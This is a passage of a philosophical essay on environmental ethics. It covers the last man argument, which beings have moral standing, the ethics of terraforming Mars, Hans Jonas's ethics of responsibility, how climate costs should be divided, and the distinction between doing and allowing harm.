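Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, describes a dilemma for the last man example. If the last man stays too close to ordinary human concerns, the verdict on him doesn't show that nature has value apart from those concerns. If he is too far from them, words such as "good" and "wrong" no longer have a clear meaning. No ordinary version of the example seems to avoid both problems. Weber's solution, the "Ultramodal Last Man", uses Routley's own work in metaphysics and logic. Standard logic lets anything follow from a contradiction, so it can't distinguish one impossible situation from another. Routley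 worked on logics that can, and Weber argues that the example can avoid both problems once it includes impossible situations.

This may show that value without valuers is coherent. It is less likely to persuade a sceptic, because anyone who distrusts their reaction to a lone man with an axe is unlikely to trust their reaction to an impossible situation.

A simpler reply is to distinguish the source of a value from the thing that has it. Elliot argued in 1978 that something can have value at a time when nobody is there to value it, as long as somebody values it at some time. A person alive in 1978 could want stands of mountain ash to survive in 2078, after that person had died. On this view, the example still works if the reader is the source of the value, and fails only if the reader is secretly worried about some loss to people.

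Not everyone thinks the last man does wrong. Altshuler reports that plenty of his students don't, and the philosopher Don Mannison asked in 1975 what anyone could say to such people. Even the earliest defender of an idea similar to the last man argument, the English philosopher G. E. Moore, changed his mind. In 1903 he asked readers to compare the most beautiful world imaginable with a mere heap of filth, when nobody would ever see either, and he thought it plainly better that the beautiful world should exist. By 1912 he believed that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

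People may also react this way to the destruction of works of art. Another Australian philosopher, Stanley Benn, imagined that everyone was going to die next Christmas Day, and suggested that art lovers would still regret it if great works were destroyed at the same time. If the reactions to forests and to paintings are of the same kind, either people have duties to paintings or the last man example doesn't show that people have duties to forests.

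### Who counts

Views about which beings matter for their own sake range from narrow to wide, and the wider ones usually include everything the narrower ones do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, strong anthropocentrism gives intrinsic value only to human beings, while weak anthropocentrism gives them so much more than anything else that human interests nearly always come first. A human-centred ethic can still demand a great deal. The philosopher John Passmore argued in 1974 that ordinary morality is enough to condemn pollution and the destruction of wild places, because they injure present and future people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* adds that pollution damages health, climate change threatens homes and the loss of species may deprive people of medicines.

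Its hardest problem is to explain why the line should fall exactly at the human species. The Routleys consider more than two dozen suggested features, including reasoning, language, a sense of shame and awareness of one's own death. A suitable feature would have to belong to all humans and no other animals, and explain why everything else is a mere resource. Babies lack most of the impressive features, and other animals have most of the common ones. The Routleys also ask why the ability to reason should decide the matter rather than the ability to mix concrete. They reject the weak version too, at least if it puts every human above every animal, because they would save a decent, kindly wombat rather than Adolf Hitler if a boat had room for only one more.

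The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that only sentient beings can be owed moral concern. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along a road does nothing against its interests, because nothing he does can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whichever species has them. This view, called sentientism, explains why both babies and mice count morally, which anthropocentrism struggles to do.

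Sentientism gives no direct weight to plants or to species. On San Clemente Island, off California, feral goats were eating plants that grew almost nowhere else, and from the 1970s the US Navy removed thousands of the goats, many by shooting. Animal welfare campaigners objected and rescued some. A sentientist can approve of the killing only if losing the plants would have been worse for people or animals than the shooting was for the goats. Many conservationists find that implausible but still think the plants were worth saving.

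Biocentrism is the view that every living thing matters morally. Kenneth Goodpaster, an American philosopher, argued in 1978 that sentience evolved because it helps animals stay alive, so it seems odd to give moral weight to sentience but not to the life it protects. Trees feel nothing, but they need water and light, and drought is bad for them. Paul Taylor added in 1981 that each organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that people rank themselves above other organisms only by standards that favor people.

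A common objection to biocentrism is that if being able to function well or badly is enough to give something a good of its own, a car engine seems to have one too. Biocentrists answer that an engine's purpose comes from its makers. That is true, but the contrast is harder to draw for a plant that breeders have shaped for centuries. The more serious difficulty is practical, because if all organisms matter equally, as Taylor held, it is hard to justify boiling drinking water. Attfield describes the resulting dilemma, in which egalitarian principles are intolerable if applied consistently and tolerable only if they make an exception for human self-defence. Goodpaster avoids it by separating whether something counts from how much it counts. On this view, a bacterium might count for so little that its interests never affect what we should do.

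### Callicott and Rolston on value

Ecocentrists hold that species and ecosystems matter in addition to the organisms in them, or even more than those organisms do. Callicott and Rolston both hold this view, though they disagree about the source of the value, as they did about whether human builders, like beavers, are part of nature.

Callicott thinks that value comes from human feelings, but that things other than humans can have it. Following the Scottish philosopher David Hume, he bases ethics on sentiment, starting with the concern that people evolved to feel for their own community. People then learn from ecology, as Leopold argued, that soil, water, plants and animals belong to that community too. Those who understand this come to value the whole community for its own sake.

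Callicott's view that valuing a thing makes it valuable runs into trouble when people's feelings conflict. Lamb imagines that some people value a wilderness for its own sake and others find it hateful. On this view, either the wilderness is both valuable and vile, or it is valuable for some people and vile for others, in which case the people who hate it have made no mistake. Callicott can appeal to the feelings that most people would have if they understood ecology, but somebody might understand it and still prefer car parks to wilderness.

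Rolston thinks people only recognize this value, because plants defended their own lives and ecosystems produced new species long before anyone was there to admire them. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, he says that valuing other species only for human interests is like basing a country's whole foreign policy on its national interest, and that neither seems fully moral.

Altshuler replies that value outside people doesn't by itself limit what people may do. Plague bacteria defend their own lives too, and nobody feels obliged to help them. Rolston would say that doctors have strong competing reasons, but he still needs to explain how a fact about a plant becomes a demand on a person. (Jonas tried to derive such a demand from human power over nature.)

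Rolston and Callicott would both condemn the last man, but they differ over whether a forested planet that no conscious being will ever know about has value. Rolston's theory implies that it does, while it is hard to see what could give it value under Callicott's. This difference has little practical effect, since people can make decisions only about places they know of.

Any form of ecocentrism also has to deal with conflicts between wholes and individuals. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan accused Leopold's followers of "environmental fascism" for being willing to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. Lynch and Wells warn that an ethic not centred on people has a "more chilling reading" once people take it seriously as a guide to action. If a forest matters for its own sake, there could be circumstances in which someone ought to let a person die to save the forest. Callicott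 replied to Regan that duties to the land add to older duties to family and humanity, which usually come first. That reply is sensible, but it leaves open when duties to the land would take priority.

### The Conguillío Statement

Thirty-three ecologists published the Conguillío Statement in 2024, declaring the values and responsibilities of their profession. One of the responsibilities is to "consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems", on the grounds that ecosystems and all living organisms need space and resources to thrive.

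The biologist Jonathan Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, replies that "intrinsic value" has two senses. In the weak sense, people value ecosystems for their own sake, as they value paintings. Newman accepts this, but says that anyone who destroys such an ecosystem wrongs the people who value it, not the ecosystem. In the strong sense, the ecosystem would have value whatever anyone thought of it, and people would have binding duties to it. Newman thinks conservationists usually need this stronger claim, and that nobody has adequately defended it.

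His main reason is that an ecosystem has no welfare. A "healthy" lake may be stable and recover quickly from disturbance, but this shows only that it works well, as an engine might, not that anything is going well for the lake. The organisms in it may have intrinsic value, but that doesn't show that the lake does, because a whole doesn't always share the properties of its parts. Attfield also points out that ecologists have largely given up the idea that nature tends towards a balance, so it is unclear which of an ecosystem's changing states would be good for it.

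Someone could reply that welfare is only one of several independent kinds of value. Newman answers with a case in which conservationists want to protect a rainforest for its own sake, but an Indigenous community hunts and clears land there. If both the forest and the community have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't decide whether to ban the hunting.

This last argument is weaker than the one about welfare. When two patients need a hospital's only ventilator, their intrinsic value doesn't decide who gets it, but nobody concludes that they have none. Newman's distinction between attitudes and facts also doesn't prove as much as he wants. If all value comes from valuers, human value does too, so if this rules out binding duties to forests, it also rules out binding duties to babies. The relevant difference between a baby and a forest is that things can go well or badly for the baby. An individual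 tree is closer to the baby in this respect than a forest is, which is a problem for conservationists, who mostly want to protect forests and species and are willing to fell particular trees.

Newman would like ecologists to argue for intrinsic value rather than assume it, but he isn't asking them to stop defending ecosystems. He notes that the statement also appeals to care and to a variety of values. His reply is compatible with a binding duty to protect a forest, provided that the duty is owed to the people and animals who depend on it.

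### Terraforming Mars

Terraforming a planet means changing its air, temperature and water so that life from Earth can live there without protection. Mars is a useful test case because it has no people, no animals and, as far as anyone can tell, no plants, though it might have microbes underground. Routley's 1973 paper mentions people who reach a new planet and destroy its ecosystems, whether to improve the place or for no particular reason.

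| What counts for its own sake | If Mars has microbes | If Mars is lifeless |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings | Acceptable if people gain more than they lose, including what science loses | Acceptable if people gain |
| Sentient beings | Depends on people and on any animals they bring | The same |
| All living things | Some reason against, of disputed strength | No objection |
| Species and ecosystems | A strong reason against for Rolston, less clear for Callicott | No objection unless landforms count too |

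The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin thinks that people should terraform Mars even if it has microbes. He argues that life has always transformed its surroundings, and that Martian life is unlikely to develop further if it hasn't by now, halfway through the Sun's lifetime. He also suspects that it is related to life on Earth, and so not unique, because meteorites could have carried microbes from one planet to the other. His appeal to life's history repeats the argument from the cyanobacteria, and it gives people no more reason to copy them.

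A human-centred view may not support Zubrin's haste, because terraforming might destroy any evidence of a second origin of life, which would be among the greatest discoveries in science. Mars could also benefit humans in ways other than providing land and minerals. In *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, Haqq-Misra (2015) argues that people should settle the planet as an independent civilisation, and that the rest of humanity might learn better ways to live from watching the settlers. The settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth, and nobody on Earth could trade with them or own Martian land. Since the settlers would control the land, they would presumably also decide whether to terraform it.

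On a sentientist view, people would owe moral concern to any animals they introduced, but not to the microbes. Most wild animals die young, many painfully, so filling a planet with them could do harm even if no existing creature suffered. A sentientist might prefer a green Mars with plants and no animals.

Biocentrists have to extend moral concern to microbes, but people kill enormous numbers of them every time they cook. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay concludes that killing individual microbes is harmless in itself, while wiping out an entire separate system of life is not. If Martian life turned out to be different from Earth's, he would keep Earth's organisms away and warm Mars to benefit the native ones. People who think life should develop undisturbed would object to this form of terraforming.

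McKay's view relies on the value of a whole kind of life, which Rolston's theory supports more easily than Callicott's. In 1986 Callicott concluded that Leopold's land ethic doesn't cover life from beyond Earth, because that ethic is based on kinship and shared community, and he turned instead to how discovering such life could benefit human beings. If meteorites did carry life between the planets, however, Martian microbes would be our distant relatives. Zubrin offers this as a reason for less concern, but on Callicott's view it would be a reason for more.

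People disagree differently about a lifeless Mars, because nothing there could be better or worse off. The philosopher Donald Scherer compared three imaginary planets called Lifeless, Flora and Fauna. Attfield reports Scherer's conclusion that Lifeless has value only as a means, while most people would see more value in Flora, where organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce. If Scherer is right, replacing a Lifeless with a Flora might be an improvement.

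Rolston is more cautious. He proposed in 1986 that people should respect any natural place that deserves a proper name, which seems to include Olympus Mons on Mars, the Solar System's tallest known volcano. The Routleys pictured moral obligations as a set of rings, with intelligent social creatures at the centre and trees and rocks in the outer rings, where only a few kinds of obligation apply. It is hard to say what people could owe a rock that quarrying on Earth doesn't already violate. Size and rarity may set some rocks apart, but people also protect cathedrals for those reasons without thinking they owe anything to the stones.

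In 1999 the philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar verdict by judging the character of people who would terraform Mars. He argued that they would show a lack of feeling for beauty and too much confidence in their own powers. The charge of overconfidence doesn't depend on the rocks having any value, and it would be hard for engineers to answer if they had never managed to control Earth's climate.

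## Whether power by itself creates duties

In the seventeenth century nobody could have had a duty to leave Mars alone, because nobody could do anything to it. Hans Jonas thought the same had once been true of the Earth's living things as a whole. People could kill a deer or clear a wood, but nature recovered, so nobody was responsible for looking after it. Modern technology gave people the power to do lasting damage, and Jonas concluded that they are now responsible for whatever they can damage. If he is right, engineers have duties that earlier people lacked, simply because they can do more. But people have no duty to do most of the things they can do, so he needs to explain why this power is different.

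### Why Jonas thought ethics had to change

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) starts with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at people who plough the soil, net fish and tame horses, but also calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas thinks older ethics rested on this view of the Earth. Ploughs only scratched the surface, and the sea never ran out of fish. People could seriously harm only other people, usually those nearby, so moral rules were about neighbours. The command to love your neighbour and the rule against treating anyone merely as a means both concern people who are alive at the same time. Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that turned up long afterwards.

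Then people began to notice damage that they had not expected. The effects of modern technology spread around the world, outlast the people who caused them, and accumulate, so each generation has to act in conditions that the previous one did not know. Jonas writes that people must now be responsible for the whole biosphere "because of our power over it". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Ethical rules have to fit the kinds of action that people are capable of.
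2. Older ethics assumed that people couldn't do nature lasting harm, and that the effects of an act stayed close to it in space and time.
3. Modern technology has made both assumptions false.
4. So ethics needs new rules, which cover the biosphere and the distant future.

The second premise slightly oversimplifies the history. The Book of Deuteronomy forbids armies to cut down fruit trees during a siege, and Plato compared the hills of Attica, stripped of their soil by rain, to the bones of a wasted body. Jonas knew of exceptions too. According to Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, he credited Marxism with being the first to make the future course of history a moral responsibility. But Plato was worried about one region, and nobody in his time had reason to fear for the whole planet.

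The third premise is true if it means that people can ruin the conditions that they and many other species depend on. Jonas doesn't need the stronger claim, which Cronon rejects, that people could end life on Earth.

It is less clear that these premises call for new rules. If a factory owner pours arsenic into a river, the rule against poisoning people covers a family fifty miles downstream whom he will never meet. If the poison stays in the mud for a century, the same rule seems to cover that family's great-grandchildren. Perhaps people only need to apply old rules across more distance and time. In a later essay, *The concept of responsibility*, Jonas (1981) concludes more cautiously that philosophers must review ethical theory and revise it if necessary.

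### The new imperative

Jonas uses Immanuel Kant's test for actions to show that the old rules are not enough. The test asks whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle. A false promise fails it, because if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe promises. But Jonas sees no contradiction in willing that the present generation be happy and that later ones be miserable, or never exist. He therefore proposes his own imperative. The plainest of its four versions is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". Jonas addresses it to governments, not to individuals as Kant does, and it concerns the actual effects of actions, which Kant's test ignores.

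Kant also held that people are ends in themselves, and Jonas acknowledges in a note to the 1981 essay that this principle has real content. It protects whoever is alive in 2200 from being poisoned for the convenience of people today. It can't so easily forbid a generation to let humanity die out painlessly, because people who never exist can't be treated as mere means. The new imperative adds most in that case and much less in ordinary cases of environmental harm, since rising seas could drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes without endangering the survival of the species.

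Jonas could answer that his first version of the imperative protects "the permanence of genuine human life", and not just survival. However, Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, finds that Jonas gives only a vague idea of what a true human being is. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) suggests that a true human being is someone who can still take responsibility. On that reading, the imperative would forbid a government to keep its citizens docile with drugs, which was one of Jonas's fears. It would not obviously forbid a government to leave them poor and flooded, so people would still need the old rules for that case.

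Jonas also has to explain why humanity should continue. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* reconstructs his argument that anyone capable of responsibility must make sure that others have this ability later, because only humans can be responsible and responsibility would vanish without them. He thinks people owe this to "the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals. But the ability to have duties doesn't obviously bring a duty to preserve that ability. People should keep their promises, for example, but they wouldn't break any by ceasing to make new ones. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a 2013 dissertation, also judges Jonas's demonstration untenable as it stands, though partly repairable.

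### The newborn child

Near the end of the 1972 essay, Jonas admits that "here is where I get stuck". He blames science for teaching people to see nature, and then themselves, as having no value, which left nothing to base new rules on. His 1979 book, published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, tries to put value back into nature. In the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, the philosopher Strachan Donnelley reconstructs the argument, which has roughly four steps:

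1. Humans have purposes and evolved within nature, so living nature in general must have purposes of some kind.
2. It is good in itself that there are beings with purposes.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
4. When such a being is vulnerable and in the power of someone who can recognise its claim, that person ought to look after it.

Power comes in only at the fourth step, where a claim that something ought to exist becomes a duty for somebody in particular. Jonas's model is a newborn baby, which will soon die unless somebody cares for it. He thinks the people around it need only see it breathing to know what to do: "Look and you know". The baby has made no agreement with its parents and can do nothing for them in return. Some philosophers hold that duties have to be mutual, which would rule out duties to future people, who can't do anything for us. *Responsibility to Nature?*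 gives Jonas's reply, that responsibility is meant for relationships in which one side has more knowledge and power. Moser describes this as a reversal of the older idea of responsibility, in which weaker people answered to God, the law or a ruler, because Jonas makes the strong answer to the weak.

His other model is the politician, who seeks power in order to take responsibility for a community. Theis thinks this comparison is too general to help much. Parents know roughly what a grown-up child will be like and when their job will be over, but a society has no age at which it is complete.

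The parents have power over the child, but they also brought it into the world. A stranger who finds a baby on a doorstep on a winter night didn't cause its situation, yet she plainly has to do something, because she is there and can help. Jonas accepts this. In a passage quoted in *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, he says that a being may fall into someone's power "by accident or, all the more binding, by my own choice". The stranger's duty is smaller, however. She must keep the baby warm and call for help, while its parents owe it an upbringing. So even in Jonas's favourite kind of case, a person's duty depends on more than their power to help.

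### Whether purposes can turn facts into duties

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Many philosophers have since held that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. Jonas replies that this view assumes nature has no value, which is itself a metaphysical claim that nobody has to accept.

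The reply works against anyone who thinks science has proved that nature is worthless, but not against Hume, whose point is about logic. Whatever nature is like, unless we assume that a frog's life matters, the fact that it tends to keep itself alive doesn't imply that anyone should let it live. Jonas adds that premise in his second step, when he says that it is good for beings with purposes to exist, so he starts from a value rather than deriving one from facts alone.

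Theis shows how little support Jonas offers for that value. Jonas calls it intuitively certain that having purposes is infinitely better than having none, and he treats this as an axiom. In a footnote, he concedes that the argument is somewhat ad hominem, because it relies on a preference his readers already have.

Jonas's first step is also doubtful. He argues that striving could not have arisen from something that didn't strive, but living things arose from chemicals that were not alive, so new features do appear. The biologist Ernst Mayr explained the apparent purposes of organisms by coded information that steers a process towards an end, as when genes guide the growth of an embryo. This explanation doesn't require matter to have aims. Theis objects that Jonas wavers between the plausible claim that organisms pursue ends and the claim that matter does, which makes little sense.

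Even if all organisms have purposes, Jonas faces the objection that Altshuler raised against Rolston, that plague bacteria also defend their own lives and nobody owes them help. Jonas can reply that people matter more, and Theis quotes him as holding that nature must give way to the "higher dignity" of humans. But since people and bacteria both have purposes, something else must explain why people matter more.

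The newborn remains Jonas's best evidence. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that if even one person felt no responsibility towards a baby, the intuition would not be universal, and neither would the theory. That standard is too strict, because someone can fail to feel a real responsibility, just as a colour-blind person can fail to see that a tomato is red. Moser reports that Jonas had considered societies that required parents to abandon certain babies, and held that their failure to recognise the child's claim did not weaken it. Donnelley, who also defends Jonas, says that philosophy has to start from experience and can offer no guarantees.

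If so, the duty to care for a helpless baby can be a starting point, as secure as any in ethics, and it needs no theory about purposes in nature. But it doesn't extend easily to everything else. Moser says the baby stands for future generations and for nature as a whole. Future people will be babies too, so the comparison fits them. An ocean can't be cold or frightened, and few people who look at plankton feel they immediately know what to do. Passmore's human-centred argument already justifies much of the care that Jonas wants for the biosphere. Anyone who wants to go further has to show that plankton matter for their own sake, and human power over plankton doesn't show that.

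### What ability adds

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that people can't have a duty to do what they are unable to do. The principle is usually credited to Kant. It doesn't work in reverse, since a person who can play the trumpet has no duty to play it. But it does explain why a new power can seem to create a new duty. In 1900 nobody could vaccinate a child against measles, so no doctor was at fault for failing to. Once the vaccine existed, doctors lost that excuse, but the reason to vaccinate was that measles kills children, which was already true in 1900.

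Jonas's own example fits the view that power is necessary for a duty but does not create one by itself. He says that people laid down the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" because they have the power to kill and often use it. Without that power the commandment would be pointless, but killing is wrong because of what it does to the victim. People can now also break up an asteroid or drive a species of whale to extinction. If they have a duty to spare only the whales, the reason must be a difference between whales and asteroids, because people have power over both.

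People who take control of something that others depend on acquire new duties, besides losing the excuse that they could not act. Suppose a company dams a river and the yearly floods stop. Families build houses on the dry land downstream and forget how to prepare for high water. The company now has to warn them before it opens the gates, although nobody had to warn them about the river's floods before the dam was built. The company has this duty because it took control of the river and let others rely on that control, so someone who merely could have built a dam does not have it.

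The principle also needs an exception for people who disable themselves. A surgeon who gets drunk before an operation can't perform it safely and shouldn't try, but the patient still has a valid complaint. Similarly, a government that closed its flood-forecasting office to avoid blame for missing a flood could still be blamed. If power were the whole source of the duty, giving up the power would be an acceptable way to escape it.

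### Who should act, and who should pay

Jonas usually writes about what "we" can do, which leaves open how people should divide the work. Power is only one possible ground for giving somebody a larger share. Others include having contributed to the harm, having benefited from it, and having a role that involves preventing it.

Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that the ability to help creates a duty to help in 1972. If a person walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. Singer generalizes that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, no matter who caused the danger or how far away the victim is. Critics find the principle too demanding, because there is always another child to save, and anyone who followed it strictly would have to give away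 most of what they earn.

If a man pushed the child into the pond and ran away, the passer-by still has to rescue the child, but he can fairly send the man the bill for his clothes. Whoever can reach the pond in time has to make the rescue, and whoever caused the emergency should pay for it. Many disputes about climate change would be clearer if people separated the question of who must act from the question of who should pay.

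Switzerland is a useful test of whether power by itself creates duties, because it is rich but has a fairly modest record of emissions. Its electricity comes mostly from rivers and nuclear power stations, and it has produced roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to date. That is more than its share of the world's people, but the United States has produced about a quarter of the total. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise 100 billion dollars a year to help poorer ones deal with climate change. Switzerland would owe about 200 million dollars a year if every country paid in proportion to its past emissions, and about 800 million if every country paid in proportion to the size of its economy. The second figure would be higher still if poor countries paid nothing.

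Benefit gives a third answer, though nobody can calculate it exactly. Well over half of the emissions from Swiss residents' consumption occur abroad, and some of the world's largest oil and coal traders operate from Geneva and Zug. Robert Nozick objected that people who merely receive a benefit haven't agreed to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, answer a similar objection by distinguishing benefits people receive passively from those they actively seek. A Geneva firm that profits from selling coal is in a different position from a child who grows up in a prosperous country, although the child's country may still owe something.

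Switzerland's role points to a larger share again, because it agreed under the 1992 United Nations climate convention to help pay for climate measures in poorer countries. It can't use its 0.2 per cent as an excuse, just as a lifeguard can't refuse to help a swimmer because he didn't push him in.

Jonas's principle that more power brings more responsibility gives conflicting answers about how much Switzerland should do about climate change. Switzerland has little power to harm the climate, because doubling its emissions would barely speed up warming. Its wealth gives it much more power to help. Switzerland's responsibility under the principle therefore depends on which kind of power counts.

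Past contribution seems the fairest basis for dividing the cost of climate damage when the polluter knew about the harm and can afford to pay. This basis often fails because many early polluters are dead, some didn't know, and some present ones are poor. People whose homes flood still need help, so those who can afford it should pay the rest. On this view, Switzerland owes more than it would based on its emissions alone, but it can complain if richer countries that pollute more pay less than it does.

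### Jonas and the duties of technologists

In a July 2026 paper, Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence. They start with obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed in the early 1600s. The forceps could have saved women and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon published his own similar design, and within a decade forceps had become standard. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its new seat belt design for free in 1959.

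Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Jonas for the idea that powerful technology calls for a new ethics in proportion to its effects. They give three reasons why technologists have special responsibilities, and by technologists they mean investors, executives and policymakers as well as engineers. Technologists can do some things that nobody else can, they can step in where others have refused to act or got stuck, and they take part in and benefit from a shared human practice of building knowledge.

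The first two reasons rest on ability and the third on benefit and role, so the paper's argument doesn't depend on the claim that power by itself creates duties. The Chamberlens didn't cause the deaths in childbirth, but they could have prevented many of them by giving up a trade secret. Singer's principle is enough to show that they acted wrongly. The principle is harder to apply to a company that has spent billions on research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is still small compared with the possible gain, but they acknowledge that some philosophers, such as Richard Miller, think the absolute size of a sacrifice matters too.

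They also say that when governments fail to meet people's basic needs, "waves of duty" spread outwards to whoever is most able to help. Two difficulties are that this rewards governments for failing and gives private companies work that voters can't easily supervise. Jonas is also an awkward ally for Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, because they want technologists to spread the benefits of their inventions more widely, while he mostly wanted people to hold back. In the 1972 essay, he complained that people had come to see endless technical progress as humanity's calling.

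### Whether stewardship leads to more control

Jonas suggests that people may now hold the biosphere in trust. Many environmentalists also describe people as stewards of nature, but others worry that a steward is a kind of manager. If power over nature brings a duty to look after it, people may think they need more power to fulfil that duty, and the extra power will bring further duties. Joseph Moore's claim that people would have to stop a future ice age is an example of how far these duties could extend.

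The Netherlands shows how such a process can work. Medieval farmers there drained peat bogs to grow crops. Drained peat shrinks and rots, so the land sank and flooded more easily. People built dykes and windmills to keep the water out, which dried the peat further, and later they replaced the windmills with stronger pumps. About a quarter of the country now lies below sea level. Jonas describes the same pattern when he remarks that "nothing also entraps like success". In his account, the artificial environment forces people to keep using the abilities that created it, and each success requires more of them.

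Jonas argues that the powerful have a duty to limit themselves. People once had reason to be humble because they could do so little, but Jonas thinks the reason now is that they can do so much more than they can foresee or judge wisely. He also holds that they have a duty to learn what their actions will do, and that they should pay more attention to bad forecasts than to good ones. Theis quotes the opening of Jonas's 1979 book, which compares technology to Prometheus unbound and asks for an ethics that will restrain his power with voluntary reins.

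Stewardship can mean restraint as well as management. Parents have great power over their children, and much of their responsibility is not to use it. The Montreal Protocol similarly restrains factories without intervening in the stratosphere. But restraint also takes power, because somebody has to enforce it. Jonas doubted that elected governments would do this well, because future generations have no vote and no lobby. In his 1979 book he considered whether an autocracy might be better at imposing the necessary sacrifices, and critics have criticized him for this ever since. An autocrat would also have more power than foresight, the imbalance Jonas feared, and fewer people would be able to point out mistakes.

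It is also easier to refrain from using a technology before people depend on it. The Dutch can refuse to drain another bog, but they can't switch off the existing pumps without flooding land where people live.

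## Causing harm and failing to prevent natural harm

Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, and many think doing harm is harder to justify. If the Dutch government switched off its pumps, families on low ground would say that the government had flooded them, even though the water did the damage. If it declined to build pumps for another country and that country flooded, it would have allowed the flood. The distinction may seem to explain why engineering needs a stronger defence than inaction, because people cause the harm an oil company does but can at most allow the harm a volcano does.

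### Where the line falls

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates the distinction between doing and allowing harm from the questions of whether the person intended the harm and whether they moved their body. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed them, while a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's money has only allowed a death, though he wanted it. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the play by doing nothing, and a donor who phones the bank to cancel a payment may let a child starve by doing something.

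An agent can cause a harm that would have happened without them. Frances Howard-Snyder gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, a colleague would have done exactly the same thing at the same time. The test of whether the harm would have happened without the agent therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. An oil firm relies on the same test when it says a rival would have sold the fuel anyway.

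The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Agents do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to block the sequence or if they remove something that was blocking it.

Removing a barrier to harm is hard to classify as either causing harm or allowing it. Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, imagines a man who jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, which an enemy then pulls away. The enemy seems to kill him. But a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others seems only to let the first patient die. McMahan proposes that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs continued effort or hasn't yet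 started to work.

By this test, a Dutch government that stopped pumping would merely allow the flood, because it provided the pumps and has to keep running them. The flooded families would still have an overwhelming complaint because they relied on the protection, like people who build houses below a dam.

### Why doing harm might be worse

Foot based the moral difference on rights. She thought negative rights, which are rights against interference, were usually stronger than positive rights to receive help. Warren Quinn tried to explain why with the case of a man trapped on a road, whom rescuers could drive over to save five other people. If they may do so whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he never has the final say over what happens to him, and his body in effect belongs to the community.

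Howard-Snyder replied that a morality could give people some say by ranking their rights in many ways, such as putting rights over the upper half of the body first. Quinn had therefore not shown what is special about negative rights. Fiona Woollard answers that doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, while a duty to help intrudes on what belongs to the helper. People need some protection from both if their bodies and belongings are really to be their own. This supports a strict rule against doing harm and a limited permission to allow it, though it doesn't determine how limited that permission should be.

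### Rachels, Kagan and Bennett

The American philosopher James Rachels attacked the moral distinction between killing and letting die in his 1975 article *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels argues that Smith is no worse than Jones. He concludes that killing is not worse in itself than letting die, and that most killings seem worse because of other factors, such as the killer's motives.

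Quinn has a good reply. People's right to keep the police out of their homes is easier to override than their right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified police raid is, if anything, worse than an ordinary break-in. So how hard an act is to justify is a separate question from how bad it is when unjustified. Neither Smith nor Jones had any justification, so the bath case can't show whether a good purpose would more easily justify letting someone die than killing them.

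Shelly Kagan also criticises the distinction but rejects Rachels's inference. The inference works only if moral considerations add up independently, so that one which makes no difference in one pair of cases can't make a difference in any other. They may instead interact, as salt improves soup but spoils coffee. Kagan objects that nobody has found a version of the distinction that both fits people's judgements and matters morally. When he refines the test for doing harm to ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently, a bystander who watches a drowning also counts as doing harm, so the test no longer separates doing harm from allowing it.

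Jonathan Bennett gave a clear version of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, then argued that it has no moral importance. Roughly, an agent does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would not. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else they could have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of a car's path allows harm, because it would still have died if they had done almost anything else. The number of alternatives seems morally trivial. Bennett suggests that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the two are morally equal when they are equally easy to avoid.

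Bennett's account misclassifies some clear killings. Howard-Snyder describes an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first hesitates. Almost anything the first assassin did would have led to the same death, so Bennett's account implies that he allowed it, although his bullet killed the victim. Bennett may therefore have shown only that a different distinction is morally unimportant. The ordinary distinction between causing and allowing harm is most defensible as a rule about how much justification an act needs, though its boundary is unclear in cases involving barriers and reliance.

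### Harm that other people cause

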